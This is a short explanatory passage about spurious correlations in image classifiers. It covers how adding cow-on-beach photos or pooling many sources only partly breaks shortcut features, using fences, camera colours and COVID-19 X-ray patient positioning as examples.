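Adding pictures of cows on beaches to the training data weakens the link between animals and landscapes but doesn't affect other spurious features. If most of the cow pictures come from farms with wire fences, or most of the camel pictures from tourists' phones, a classifier can still use the fences or the image quality. The new pictures can also add a spurious feature. If one photographer takes all the beach cows with the same camera, the classifier may learn to associate that camera's colours with cows.

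Collecting pictures from many unrelated sources reduces this danger, because it can also break correlations that nobody has noticed. But it only works for features that vary between sources. Patient positioning was a similar cue in both sets of COVID-19 X-rays, so adding another hospital that positions patients the same way would leave that cue as useful in training as before.
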